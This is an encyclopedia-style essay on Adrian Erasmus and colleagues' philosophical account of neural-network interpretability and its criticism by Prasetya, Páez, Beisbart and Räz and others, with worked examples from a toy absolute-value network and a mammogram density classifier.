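# Adrian Erasmus's account of interpretability: reception and criticism in the philosophy of AI

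## What Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher claim

An artificial neural network is a computing system built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are accurate, and an image classifier may have millions of them. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight, but few people would learn from them why the network put an image in a particular class. This complaint motivates explainable AI (XAI), the research field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems explainable or understandable to people.

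Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that ordinary scientific explanations of neural networks already exist, but that people don't understand them. They define interpreting a network as turning an explanation of it into one that is easier to understand. The paper appeared online in November 2020 and in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2021. Adrian Erasmus specialises in general philosophy of science and philosophy of medicine, according to his University of Alabama profile. Tyler Brunet is a philosopher of biology, and Eyal Fisher worked at the Cancer Research UK Cambridge Institute.

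Their main examples are medical. Clinics already use AI systems to read scans and recommend treatments, and people want explanations of the outputs so that they can justify a decision to a patient, catch a faulty rule or judge whether a system deserves trust. On a widely held view, more accurate systems are less explainable, because hard diagnostic problems require complex networks, which are harder to explain. Erasmus and colleagues point out that if this is right, and nobody can assess the trustworthiness of a system with low explainability, then nobody can assess the trustworthiness of the most accurate systems. They find this odd, since accuracy should count towards trust.

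Some writers respond by preferring simpler systems, and others by looking for ways to make systems more explainable. Still others deny there is a problem, either because human decision makers are no more transparent or because a simple model sometimes does just as well. Erasmus and colleagues think all of these responses depend on what "explanation" means, and that the machine learning literature conflates it with "understanding" and "interpretation". They therefore ask whether complexity undermines explanation as philosophers of science have defined it.

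### Four models of explanation

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim introduced the terms "explanandum" and "explanans" in 1948. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the phenomenon to be explained, and the explanans is the set of sentences that account for it. Models of explanation differ over what has to connect the two.

In a deductive-nomological (DN) explanation, the explanandum follows from the explanans by a sound deduction, and the explanans must contain at least one law without which the deduction would fail. ("Nomological" means, roughly, "lawful".) For example, magnetic fields attract ferrous metals, and someone brings a magnet close to a steel bearing on a table, so the bearing moves. Not every true generalisation is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats Hempel's contrast between the law that gases expand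 under heat at constant pressure and the statement that every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald. Even if the second statement is true, it does not explain why any member is bald.

Hempel added inductive-statistical (IS) explanation for cases where the laws are statistical. For example, if a patient takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers, the high probability of recovery for people who take penicillin explains the recovery but does not guarantee it.

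In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical (CM) model (1984), an explanation shows where a phenomenon sits in the causal structure of the world. It cites causal processes, such as a sound wave travelling through air, and causal interactions, in which processes meet and change one another. For example, noise-cancelling works because a sound wave interferes with its inverse.

The new mechanist (NM) model comes largely from biology. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a set-up condition and a termination condition. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the entities are cells, transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. A complete description of a mechanism leaves no gaps between the set-up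 and termination conditions.

### Explaining what a network does

A very small network is enough to show the DN model at work. Erasmus and colleagues imagine one that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, and they write down only the function, h(x) = |x|. The wiring that follows is this reference's own illustration. The input x goes to two hidden units, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. Each applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common function that returns a positive number unchanged and returns 0 for anything else. The output unit adds the two results:

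h(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Give this network the input −3. The first hidden unit computes 1 × (−3) = −3, and ReLU makes that 0. The second computes (−1) × (−3) = 3, which ReLU leaves alone. The output is 0 + 3 = 3. Set out as a DN explanation:

1. For every input x, the network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
2. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive, and 0 otherwise.
3. The input was −3.
4. Therefore the output was 3.

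The first two lines play the part of the law, the third is an observation and the fourth is the explanandum.

Erasmus and colleagues do the same with a network that hospitals use. Constance Lehman and colleagues described it in 2019 in *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*. It sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, from fatty to dense. Dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. The team trained the network on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,677 (Erasmus and colleagues print 8,977). In testing, it agreed with expert readings 77 per cent of the time across the four categories, and 87 per cent when the only categories were dense and non-dense. Eight radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital then reviewed 10,763 of its assessments in routine practice and accepted 94 per cent, according to the radiological society RSNA, in *Artificial Intelligence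 Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*.

Whether a mammogram is classified as dense matters to patients. Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density*, note that 38 US states require patients with dense tissue to be notified. They compared 85,124 mammograms from before and after two clinical sites adopted a deep-learning density model in 2018. The odds of a "dense" classification fell at both sites and rose at a third site that never had the model. So a patient might well ask why a particular mammogram was classified as dense.

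The classifier is a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition design with 18 layers. The first 17 are convolutional, meaning they pass small grids of weights across the image, and the last connects each input to every output. The network converts an image, encoded as a list of numbers, into a short list of scores, and the system assigns the image to the most probable class. For a DN explanation of one classification, Erasmus and colleagues would list the architecture, the weights on all the nodes and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the system chooses the most probable class. These premises entail that the system puts image I in class c. They call this an explanation-sketch, Hempel's term for an outline with the details still to fill in, but it is the same kind of explanation as the four lines about −3.

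The other models apply too. An IS explanation would have a different explanandum, the classifier's accuracy, and would cite the training procedure and the training images as grounds for expecting it to be high. A CM explanation would treat the operations of each layer as causal processes and the signals between nodes and layers as interactions. In an NM explanation, the nodes and layers are the entities, signalling is the activity, the configured network with its input is the set-up condition, and the classification is the termination condition. The explanation could also include the hardware's circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues see no reason to include them until there is some sign that a classification depends on what happens there.

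### Why complexity makes no difference

Erasmus and colleagues' indefeasibility thesis is that adding complexity to an explanation "does not entail that the phenomenon is any less explainable". On their view, an explanans that lists every weight in a ResNet-18 would not be disqualified by its enormous size.

For the DN model, the argument is that if an explanandum follows from a law L and some observations, it still follows from laws when L is replaced with a longer list of laws, L₁ to Lₙ, that jointly entail L. In the small network, the output 3 follows in one step from the law h(x) = |x| and the input −3. If we replace that law with the two weights, the definition of ReLU and the final addition, which together entail it, the deduction takes several steps but is just as valid.

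Some changes to an explanans do not count as added complexity in this sense. In a familiar philosophers' example, someone hexes some salt before dissolving it. Mentioning the hex makes the explanation worse, because the hex is irrelevant, but the conclusion still follows. Replacing "all salt dissolves" with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", however, contradicts what we know about salt, so the result is no longer an explanation.

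Adding a statistical law or fact to an IS explanation can raise or lower the probability of the explanandum. Erasmus and colleagues accept that this may make the explanation less successful, but it is still an IS explanation because the inductive relation between explanans and explanandum remains. For the two causal models, they argue that "complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less", since adding processes, entities or activities makes the explanation longer without changing its type.

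The thesis relies on a definition of explanation that doesn't depend on the audience. On Erasmus and colleagues' view, something is an explanation if it maps accurately onto the world in one of the four ways, whether or not anybody finds it satisfying. They leave out James Woodward's influential interventionist account, which ties explanation to what would have happened under different conditions, partly because they read it as asking for explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying". Some philosophers hold that explanations are physical things in the world, not descriptions of them. This would make the thesis easy to defend, since every network would have an explanation simply because it exists. Erasmus and colleagues don't rely on this view because, they say, nobody who calls for explainable AI is asking for that kind of explanation.

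Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher admit that, on their account, many bad explanations count as explanations. Yunus Prasetya challenged their thesis in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), using a fifth model of explanation. Erasmus and Brunet's reply, *Interpretability and Unification* (2022), restates the point: "Unimpressive explanations are still explanations."

### Explanation without understanding

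Erasmus and colleagues use two conditions on understanding to explain why everyone feels that explanations are missing if the explanations exist. They take these conditions to be common ground among recent philosophers of understanding. The first is that understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it. The second is that understanding also requires something "not dependent on the qualities of the explanation alone".

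Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires beyond an explanation. Henk de Regt requires an intelligible theory, one whose characteristic consequences a scientist can recognise without exact calculation. Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa both speak of "grasping" an explanation, which Strevens treats as a psychological state and Khalifa as a cognitive state resembling scientific knowledge. On all three accounts, understanding depends partly on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation of the density classifier that the radiologist using the classifier does not.

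Under the first condition, understanding something requires an explanation of it, but a person can have an explanation without understanding it. For example, a student who has never encountered ReLU can have the four-line deduction about −3 in front of her and not understand it. Erasmus and colleagues regard this as a normal stage of learning.

This is also their reply to philosophers who hold that an explanation has to suit its audience. They argue that understanding, rather than explanation, depends on the audience. People differ in how much complexity they can take in, so complexity can prevent understanding even though it cannot prevent explanation. Any trade-off with accuracy is between accuracy and understandability.

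### Interpretation

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable", a definition later criticized as stipulative. The interpretandum is the explanation that somebody finds hard to understand, and the interpretans is the one offered in its place. A process of interpretation shows how the interpretans relates to the interpretandum. On this view, talk of interpreting data or a network is shorthand for doing something to an explanation that involves the data or the network. Interpretability is then the ability to provide an interpretation.

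For the network with input −3, the four-line deduction is the interpretandum. A simpler explanation is that the network drops the sign of its input, so −3 gives 3. The process of interpretation is the short proof that connects the two. If x is positive, the first hidden unit returns x and the second returns 0. If x is negative, the first returns 0 and the second returns −x, which is x without its minus sign. If x is 0, both units and the output are 0.

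Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations by three contrasts, which can combine.

An interpretation can be partial or total. "Drop the sign" is partial because it has a new explanans, but the explanandum is still that the network returned 3 for −3. An interpretation is also partial if it changes only the route from explanans to explanandum, as when someone finds a shorter proof from the same premises. In a total interpretation, all the parts change. Suppose x records how many degrees a room is above its thermostat setting. We can then say that the network reports a gap of three degrees because the room is three degrees too cold and the network gives the size of a gap without its direction. In Erasmus and colleagues' own example, an explanation of tissue classification mentions an unexplained variable v throughout. Someone then works out that v stands for radiologically white tissue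 and rewrites every part accordingly. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that if the new explanation has a different explanandum, it is unclear why it should help anyone understand the old one. Some special relationship has to hold between the two, and they suggest approximation or isomorphism.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher distinguish global from local explanations. One explanation is local relative to another if and only if it explains a subset of what the other explains. For positive inputs, for example, the small network returns x. The law "h(x) = x for positive x" is simpler than "drop the sign", but it covers only some of the same outputs. In their version of this case, the inputs are −1 and 1, and the full explanation accounts for both outputs while the local one accounts only for the second. Widely used XAI methods such as LIME and SHAP, as they describe them, define a distance between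 inputs and fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near one of them. At the extreme, a local explanation covers a single classification, by identifying the pixels that did most to make the network classify one mammogram as dense.

**Approximative or isomorphic.** This distinction concerns how closely the new model matches the old. One measure of the mismatch between a network f and its simpler stand-in g is the squared deviation, ∫(f(x) − g(x))² dx. In distillation, researchers collect a network's outputs for many inputs and train a second model, often a decision tree, to reproduce them. For the absolute-value network, a crude tree might divide the range from −4 to 4 into four equal intervals and output 3, 1, 1 and 3. It is never off by more than 1, and its squared deviation is 8/3. A tree with eight intervals can reduce that to 2/3, but it needs twice as many rules. Trees can approximate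 a network to any desired accuracy, but Erasmus and colleagues note that for useful networks they tend to become very large. The trade-off is therefore properly described as one between accuracy and understandability.

They say that once the match is arbitrarily close, we have in a way moved from approximation to isomorphism, and any remaining benefit comes from the new form being more familiar. "Drop the sign" is an example. It agrees with the ReLU formula on every number, yet a person can understand one and not the other, much as someone can understand an English sentence but not its translation.

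Erasmus and colleagues deliberately leave open which features make an explanation understandable, and they warn against assuming that only simple or linear models qualify. They advise those who call for explainable medical AI to ask for interpretability instead. Clinics could then keep complex, accurate systems and add interpretations suited to the engineers, doctors or patients who need them.

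## Whether neural networks already have explanations

Prasetya challenges the indefeasibility thesis with a fifth model of explanation, the unificationist account, which Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 and Philip Kitcher developed. Prasetya agrees that complexity never disqualifies an explanation on the four models that Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but argues that it matters a great deal on the unificationist account.

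### Kitcher's three measures

Unificationists hold that science explains by deriving many different facts in the same few ways. Newton's laws, for example, cover planets, projectiles and tides. Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, makes the idea more precise with argument patterns. An argument pattern starts with a derivation in which dummy letters replace some of the non-logical words. A sentence about the sickle-cell gene variant might become "organisms with two copies of A develop P". The pattern also includes filling instructions, which state what may replace each letter (a gene variant for A, a trait for P), and a classification, which states which lines are premises and how the others follow.

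Let K be the set of claims that scientists accept at a given time. Some members of K can be derived from others in many ways, and Kitcher defines the explanatory store, E(K), as the set of derivations that best unifies K. A set unifies K better the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it uses and the more stringent those patterns are. A pattern is more stringent the more it restricts which arguments can fit it. "If p then q; p; therefore q" is not stringent because it fits arguments about anything, while a Newtonian pattern is stringent because its letters can stand only for masses, positions, velocities and forces. Kitcher gives no formula for weighing these three criteria against each other, and he allows that there may sometimes be no fact about which set unifies K best.

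Prasetya applies the three measures to the breast density classifier. It does well on stringency, since only numbers that encode pixels can go into the first layer. It does badly on range, because it sorts only images of breast tissue. It also does badly on fewness, he argues, because the DN explanation that Erasmus and colleagues sketch has a premise for every weight. Lehman and colleagues did not publish the number of weights, but PyTorch's documentation page *resnet18* lists 11,689,512 parameters for the standard ResNet-18. That version sorts images into 1,000 categories, and one with four categories needs slightly fewer parameters. Prasetya dismisses as gerrymandering any attempt to join the premises with "and" and count them as one.

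However, the count is a problem because Kitcher replaces the proposal to minimise the number of premises with one to minimise the number of patterns. A pattern can have any number of lines and doesn't have to contain one particular network's weights. We can write "the network has weights w₁ to wₙ" and use filling instructions to substitute whatever numbers the network stores. The same pattern then covers the density classifier and every other ResNet-18. The weights play the role that masses and positions play in a Newtonian derivation, where deriving the motions of a million stars takes millions of numbers but no more laws than for two stars.

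Prasetya could still object that the weights are unexplained. He allows that the verdict would change if all the weights could be derived from a smaller set of principles. Training is a candidate, since the starting weights, the training images and the rule for adjusting the weights together determine the final weights. Appealing to training adds a lot of data but only one more pattern.

### Whether a less unifying derivation explains

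In a different reply, Erasmus and Brunet grant that adding a description of a network can make our stock of arguments less unified, since the description may help to explain only that network's outputs. But they deny that this turns an explanation into a non-explanation. Kitcher holds that all explanation is deductive, and Prasetya accepts that complexity cannot spoil a deductive explanation. Erasmus and Brunet argue that making a derivation more complex may move it from E(K) to a less unifying set, but that this set still unifies K to some extent, so a unificationist should accept the derivation. Prasetya's presentation is open to this reply because he treats explanation on the unificationist account as a matter of degree.

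Kitcher's text does not support them. He writes that to count as an acceptable ideal explanation, a derivation "must belong to the explanatory store", and the store is only the set of derivations that unifies best. His main test cases are valid derivations that fall outside it. For example, we can derive the height of a tower from the length of its shadow, the elevation of the sun and the laws of light. But we normally explain an object's size by how it came about and what has happened to it since. Adding a shadow pattern to this one would increase the number of patterns without yielding new conclusions, and replacing it with the shadow pattern would leave us unable to derive the sizes of objects that cast no shadow. Kitcher concludes that the shadow derivation does not explain the tower's height at all. He treats the hexed salt in the same way, and although he calls a variant about "hexable"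 salt "not as badly nonexplanatory" as the original, he still counts both derivations as failures.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a slightly weaker claim, that belonging to the store shows that a derivation is "a good or acceptable explanation". This might leave room for bad explanations outside the store. Kitcher also relaxes the requirement. A derivation with a new pattern can answer a why-question if scientists would rationally adopt the pattern on seeing it, and the correct explanations are those that would be in the store at the ideal limit of inquiry. Neither concession makes a derivation an explanation just because it unifies a little.

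Erasmus and Brunet could give a better reply. Kitcher excludes the shadow pattern from E(K) because there is a better way to derive the heights of towers. It is hard to think of a better way to derive the fact that the classifier put image I in class c. If there isn't one, then we can derive fewer conclusions without the network pattern, and it has a decent claim to be in E(K) after all. The strength of that claim depends on trade-offs that Kitcher leaves open.

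Erasmus and Brunet also argue that unificationism is a standard for judging theories, not single explanations, so we should ask how unified AI research is. They point to gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, which researchers use on many kinds of network. ResNet-18 can sort everyday photographs as well as mammograms. Interpretability methods also unify, since a decision tree can approximate many different networks. Erasmus and Brunet claim only "at least a modicum of unification" and concede that AI may have no Newton or Darwin yet. But using one method on a thousand networks gives a thousand different trees, and showing that those trees explain their networks by a common pattern takes further argument.

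Erasmus and colleagues could also reject unificationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection Barnes made in 1992. Newton's laws let us derive the planets' present positions from their future ones, and these derivations unify just as well as forward ones, yet we don't ordinarily think the future explains the present. Prasetya accepts that such objections are available but notes that the other four models face objections too. He suggests asking in what sense AI systems are explainable, instead of whether they are, and Erasmus and Brunet agree.

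### Páez's dilemma

In *Axe the X in XAI*, a chapter that circulated in 2024 and appeared in a 2026 volume, Páez rejects the claim, which Prasetya grants, that opaque networks are scientifically explainable. Páez argues that this claim is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever physically or computationally produces a prediction, known or unknown, then every prediction has one. If an explanation is a text that truly describes what produced the prediction, then Páez thinks we cannot always give one. Erasmus and colleagues don't rely on the first reading, so the argument depends on the second.

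Even if the indefeasibility thesis is true and complexity never spoils an explanation, there may have been no explanation to begin with. We also can't show that one exists by starting from the absolute-value network and adding units until we reach a ResNet-18, because each new unit makes a different network with different outputs to explain, not a longer explanation of the same output. The claim that explanations exist therefore depends on the sketches that Erasmus and colleagues give for the density classifier, which Páez examines one model at a time.

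Hempel requires the law in a deductive-nomological (DN) explanation to be general in form, so a finite list of particular facts doesn't qualify, however long it is. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is such a list, since it gives the values of individual weights. The network is also custom-made for a single purpose, and the features in its training data need not correspond to natural kinds.

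Páez is right about the list, but the DN explanation of the output 3 began instead with "for every input x, the network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)", which covers inputs that nobody has tried. We can also infer from this premise what the output would have been for a different input, whereas we can't infer from the baldness of the 1964 school board whether a new member would go bald. But the premise still mentions a particular network. If we replace it with "anything that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) returns 3 for −3", we have arithmetic instead of a law of nature. On a strict reading of Hempel, neither version is the kind of law that a DN explanation needs. This is the strongest of Páez's objections to the DN explanation.

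A looser notion of law would help. Kitcher suggests that the laws accepted at a given time are the universal premises of explanatory derivations. These include "mini-laws", such as that certain genes regularly produce certain traits in certain environments. A statement about how every copy of a network responds to its inputs could be a mini-law. However, to adopt this notion, Erasmus and colleagues would also have to adopt Kitcher's test for which derivations are explanatory.

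Páez adds that networks are nonlinear, so the effect of changing one input depends on the others, and no single lawlike statement captures how inputs relate to outputs. The small network is also nonlinear, since it returns 3 for both −3 and 3 but 0 for their sum. The deduction still worked. Erasmus and colleagues accept that nonlinearity makes a large network hard to understand.

Páez also argues that nobody can check whether the premises are true. We have no direct access to a network's hidden layers, and many settings of the weights give equally accurate models, so we can't tell which setting produced a given output. A true description exists, but it is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

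This is wrong about anyone who has the model file. Páez appeals to a textbook definition by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, on which a model is identifiable if enough training data can rule out all but one setting of its parameters. That definition concerns what we can infer about the weights from data. Suppose we swap the two hidden units in the small network, so that the first has weight −1 and the second has weight 1. The outputs stay the same for every input, so no amount of input-output data will reveal which version we have. But we can read the weights in the file. PyTorch, for example, offers a trained ResNet-18 as a 44.7-megabyte file that contains every weight. A hospital that rents a system without access to the file may be unable to give a DN explanation of its outputs, but this is because of the contract, and the same would be true if the network had only two hidden units.

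The inductive-statistical (IS) explanation is harder to defend. A trained classifier doesn't behave randomly, so there is no probability to cite for a single output. Erasmus and colleagues try to explain the classifier's accuracy instead, but Páez objects that Hempel designed the IS model for individual events, such as one patient's recovery. Erasmus and colleagues also propose to use details of the training process as statistical laws, but they don't state any such law. And explaining a correct classification by saying that the classifier is usually correct only repeats its test results.

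These objections succeed against the IS model, but training data can explain accuracy in another way. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, a chapter in the same volume, Buijsman (2026) gives the example of face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. The training images had mostly shown people with light skin, and training on more representative images reduced the gap significantly. This explains the gap by showing what would have made it smaller, which is the kind of explanation Woodward describes. Erasmus and colleagues had set Woodward's account aside.

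### Causes or mathematics

In Salmon's CM model, causal processes are physical. Páez objects that only numbers pass between the nodes of a network, so talk of causal interactions between nodes is only an analogy. The NM model fails for the same reason, since it requires a real mechanism. Buijsman agrees that strictly causal accounts don't apply, arguing that a network is an abstract object. It approximates a mathematical function, and like other software it can run on any number of machines without being identical to what happens in any of them.

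Yet Buijsman accepts that a causal process occurs whenever a computer runs the network. Whether a causal explanation is possible therefore depends on what is being explained. The mathematical fact that a certain function assigns class c to image I has no cause, but a hospital's computer displaying the word "dense" on a particular morning is an event with causes. A patient who asks why her mammogram came out as dense could be asking about that event.

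Páez doubts that anyone could match the electronics to the mathematical operations, and cites Juan Durán's point that each run of an algorithm uses different physical elements. But engineers build computers so that electrical states stand for numbers in a known way. If different runs use different parts of the memory, that doesn't make a description in terms of layers and signals false, and it is a good reason to describe the process that way.

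An explanation in terms of layers may still not have satisfied Salmon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have denied that the ideal gas law explains the behaviour of a gas, because the law doesn't trace the continuous causal processes of the molecules. Layers are also a much higher level of description than electrons. But the same standard would rule out most explanations in biology, psychology and economics, so it is a weak objection to networks in particular.

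Buijsman proposes that we explain networks as we explain mathematical facts, by showing what depends on what. A different input would have produced a different output, and different training data would have produced a different function. Some such claims are awkward in mathematics, where a false result could not have been true, so Buijsman borrows a theory of counterfactuals that allows for impossible worlds.

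The direction of explanation is a harder problem. We explain outputs by inputs and not the reverse, but the dependence seems to run both ways, and some tools calculate the smallest change in the input that would give a desired output. Buijsman answers that any machine running the network must have the input before it computes the output. This is sensible, but it relies on causation in the machine to settle the direction of explanation, so the mathematical account isn't wholly independent of the causal one.

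On the mathematical view, a DN derivation of a classification is just a calculation. Erasmus and colleagues might welcome this, since calculations are easy to produce, but not every calculation explains its result. Kitcher describes how mathematicians had found formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree by the end of the eighteenth century, using special tricks for the harder cases. Lagrange thought that deriving the formulas did not show why these equations have them. Galois later supplied a general theory that did. Multiplying and adding through 11 million weights to reach "dense" looks more like one of those tricks than like Galois's theory.

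### Whole models

Páez also objects that all four models explain individual facts or events, while much XAI research aims to explain an entire trained model, which is more like a law than an event. Philosophers have no agreed account of how to explain laws, and Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in 1948 that they could not offer one. Kitcher describes the difficulty this way: any law follows from the conjunction of itself and some other law, but that derivation does not explain it.

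This is partly overstated. Machamer, Darden and Craver's mechanisms produce "regular changes", so the NM model is not restricted to single events. We can also derive a general fact about the small network from its wiring, namely that it returns |x| for every x. But Páez is right that Erasmus and colleagues have no way to say which derivations of general facts are explanatory. Kitcher's account is meant to do this, so its omission from *What is Interpretability?* matters more for explaining whole models than for explaining single classifications.

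Some general facts about networks have explanations that don't mention individual weights. Buijsman cites a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that, except in special cases, no system can satisfy all three of the common statistical definitions of fairness between two groups that they consider. If a disease is more common in women than in men, the theorem explains why a system that is fair by one definition is unfair by another, whatever its weights are.

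Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, takes an example from a 2014 piece by Olah. A network has to separate the numbers from −1/3 to 1/3 (class A) from those between −1 and −2/3 or between 2/3 and 1 (class B). If it has only one hidden unit, whose output either never falls or never rises as the input increases, the outputs for A stay between those for the two halves of B, so no single cut-off separates the classes. Two hidden units are enough. For instance, they can compute the input's absolute value, which is at most 1/3 for A and at least 2/3 for B, so a cut-off at 1/2 works.

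Rabiza calls this a topological explanation because it appeals to the structure of the network and the data instead of particular parameters, and thinks such explanations are well suited to large networks. Rabiza notes that this is a toy example. It explains why a whole class of networks fails at a task, but nobody has an explanation this short for why a ResNet-18 classified one mammogram as dense.

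## Whether interpretation is a relation between two explanations

Even if a long derivation explains a classification, interpreting a network may not mean reworking that derivation. Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz, of the University of Bern, raise this doubt in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), a survey of the philosophical literature on interpretability. They call Erasmus and colleagues' distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative" for two reasons. First, computer scientists strive to make networks explainable, so explainability can't be trivial. Second, computer scientists who try to make a network interpretable seem to start with a model they want to understand, not with an explanation they can't follow.

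### Whether the definition fits usage

A stipulative definition can still be a good one. Beisbart and Räz themselves see room for "conceptual engineering" here. They report that neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on how to separate the two terms, so any precise definition will depart from someone's usage. But Erasmus and colleagues can't simply dismiss the charge, because they present their account as consistent with many uses of the word in machine learning.

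Researchers use the word "interpretable" in different ways. Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, say that explanations must be interpretable, so they at least apply the word to explanations. Biran and Cotton call a system interpretable if people can understand its operations. Gilpin and colleagues want a description of a system's internals that people can understand. Neither of the last two definitions refers to an earlier explanation.

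Even Ribeiro and colleagues use "interpretable" differently from Erasmus and colleagues. They want the explanation itself to give the user a qualitative understanding of how the inputs relate to the output. For Erasmus and colleagues, an explanation is interpretable if someone can provide a more understandable explanation for it. By that standard, the derivation with 11 million weights becomes interpretable once somebody produces a good small decision tree, even though the derivation is still unreadable.

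The argument from researchers' efforts is weaker. Erasmus and colleagues can say that people who ask for explainability want understandable explanations, and that these are hard to get. Researchers would make the same efforts on either view, so their efforts can't show which view is right.

A better version of the argument is that researchers may be striving for explanations that nobody has, even if every single classification already has one. Later in the survey, Beisbart and Räz write that "actual explanations of how DNNs [deep neural networks] work are not available yet". They also discuss Tishby, Zaslavsky and Shwartz-Ziv, who try to explain why deep networks do well on new data in terms of a trade-off between predicting accurately and compressing the input. The University of Bern's project page *Improving Interpretability. Philosophy of Science Perspectives on Machine Learning* lists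 similar questions: why networks succeed, what they learn and how far their success extends. Deriving one output does not answer any of these questions.

### Merging the terms or dropping them

Beisbart and Räz would rather treat explainability and interpretability as the same thing and define both in terms of understanding. They suggest objectual understanding, roughly a grasp of something as a connected whole, because people who want interpretability ask several kinds of question and only some call for explanations. They accept that this may not produce a unified picture, and add that the two words are not what ultimately matters.

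A more radical option is to do without the notion of interpretability. Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" and related terms lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms. This makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretable systems, which include justifying a model's results, dealing with discrimination and combining human judgement with a model's. As Beisbart and Räz report her view, we can state such goals without mentioning interpretability, and we should pursue them that way. For example, a hospital worried that its density classifier is less accurate for some group of women could compare the outputs with radiologists' readings for each group, without knowing anything about the model's weights.

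Beisbart and Räz think this conclusion is too quick, because interpretability may be valuable in itself, and it may also be useful for many purposes, as money is. Their first answer is weak, since they concede that people usually seek to understand phenomena they find worth studying, "not just any phenomenon", and one hospital's classifier may not be among them.

The comparison with money is more promising, but it works only if the same understanding serves many ends. On their own view, interpretability covers many different questions, and an answer to one may be useless for another. Knowing which pixels mattered in one mammogram could help a radiologist check that result without helping an auditor estimate error rates. But discovering that a classifier relies on a mark left by one clinic's scanner would help with all three problems above. How far Krishnan is right probably varies by case.

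In a more modest reply, Erasmus and colleagues find it plausible that problems of opacity have other solutions, but say it doesn't follow that we should give up on defining interpretability, especially while writers keep conflating it with other notions. This seems right, since we can define an imprecise term instead of dropping it.

Beisbart and Räz suggest that explanations of networks must be true, while understanding of them may rest on simplified models that are partly false. So we might understand a network to some degree through a small decision tree before anyone can explain it. One drawback of treating "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms is that we then need other words to describe that situation. Erasmus and colleagues would instead describe it as a true explanation that few can understand and an approximate one that more people can, though they do have separate terms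 for these two explanations.

### Interpreting without an explanation in hand

The remaining objection is that people who interpret networks have no prior explanation to interpret. Erasmus and Brunet's 2022 reply was to Prasetya, not to Beisbart and Räz, but an answer can be drawn from the original paper. Erasmus and colleagues say there that talk of "interpreting an ANN" (an artificial neural network) is derivative. It means either explaining the network or doing something to an explanation that involves the network. On this view, researchers who say they want to interpret a model are speaking loosely, and their wording doesn't show that there is no prior explanation.

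They also argue that LIME and distillation fit the pattern, since each replaces the network with a simpler model, which yields a second explanation. However, both methods need only the network's outputs for a range of inputs, so people can use them without having the original explanation. Suppose the absolute-value network sits behind a web page. A visitor types in −4, −3, 2 and 5, gets back 4, 3, 2 and 5, and concludes that the network drops the sign. She has never seen the weights or the ReLU formula, so she can't have done anything to the explanation that mentions them.

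Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the explanation exists whether or not she has seen it, and that hers is suitably related to it. But this changes their definition, because they describe interpretation as something one does to an explanation, and the interpretandum as an explanation "we begin with". If a suitable relation between the two explanations were enough, a lucky guess about the network would also be an interpretation.

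The interpretandum also has little role in the weaker definition. To see how well a tree approximates a network, we compare their outputs, for example by the squared deviation. This comparison requires the network but no explanation of it. People who use LIME or distillation have a model and want to understand how it behaves, so Beisbart and Räz's account describes what they do more naturally.

### The trace of a computation

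Mechanistic interpretability is a better case for Erasmus and colleagues, because its researchers look inside the network. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as producing explanations that concern the network and not the software around it, refer to real entities inside the network, give a step-by-step causal account, and make testable predictions.

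In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that every neural network has at least one trivial explanation, which they call the straightforward explanation. For a given input, this is the full trace of the network's computation, which amounts to a formal proof that the input produces the output. For the absolute-value network and the input −3, the trace is the short calculation that gives 3. The trace of a ResNet-18 has the same form but many millions of steps.

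Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) grades the trace against a list of explanatory virtues taken from the philosophy of science. The trace is accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable, and it is causal in the required sense. But it isn't simple, since it doesn't compress the weights, and it doesn't unify, since it treats every input separately. It also makes no novel predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the trace is a valid explanation but typically not a good one, which is very close to Erasmus and Brunet's remark that unimpressive explanations are still explanations.

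So the trace looks like the explanation that Beisbart and Räz found missing. Anyone with the model file can produce it, hardly anyone can learn much from it, and researchers want something better. But it may not be the deductive-nomological explanation that Erasmus and colleagues sketch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the trace provides no general laws or principles, which agrees with Páez's complaint about lists of weights. The trace fits the two causal models more easily.

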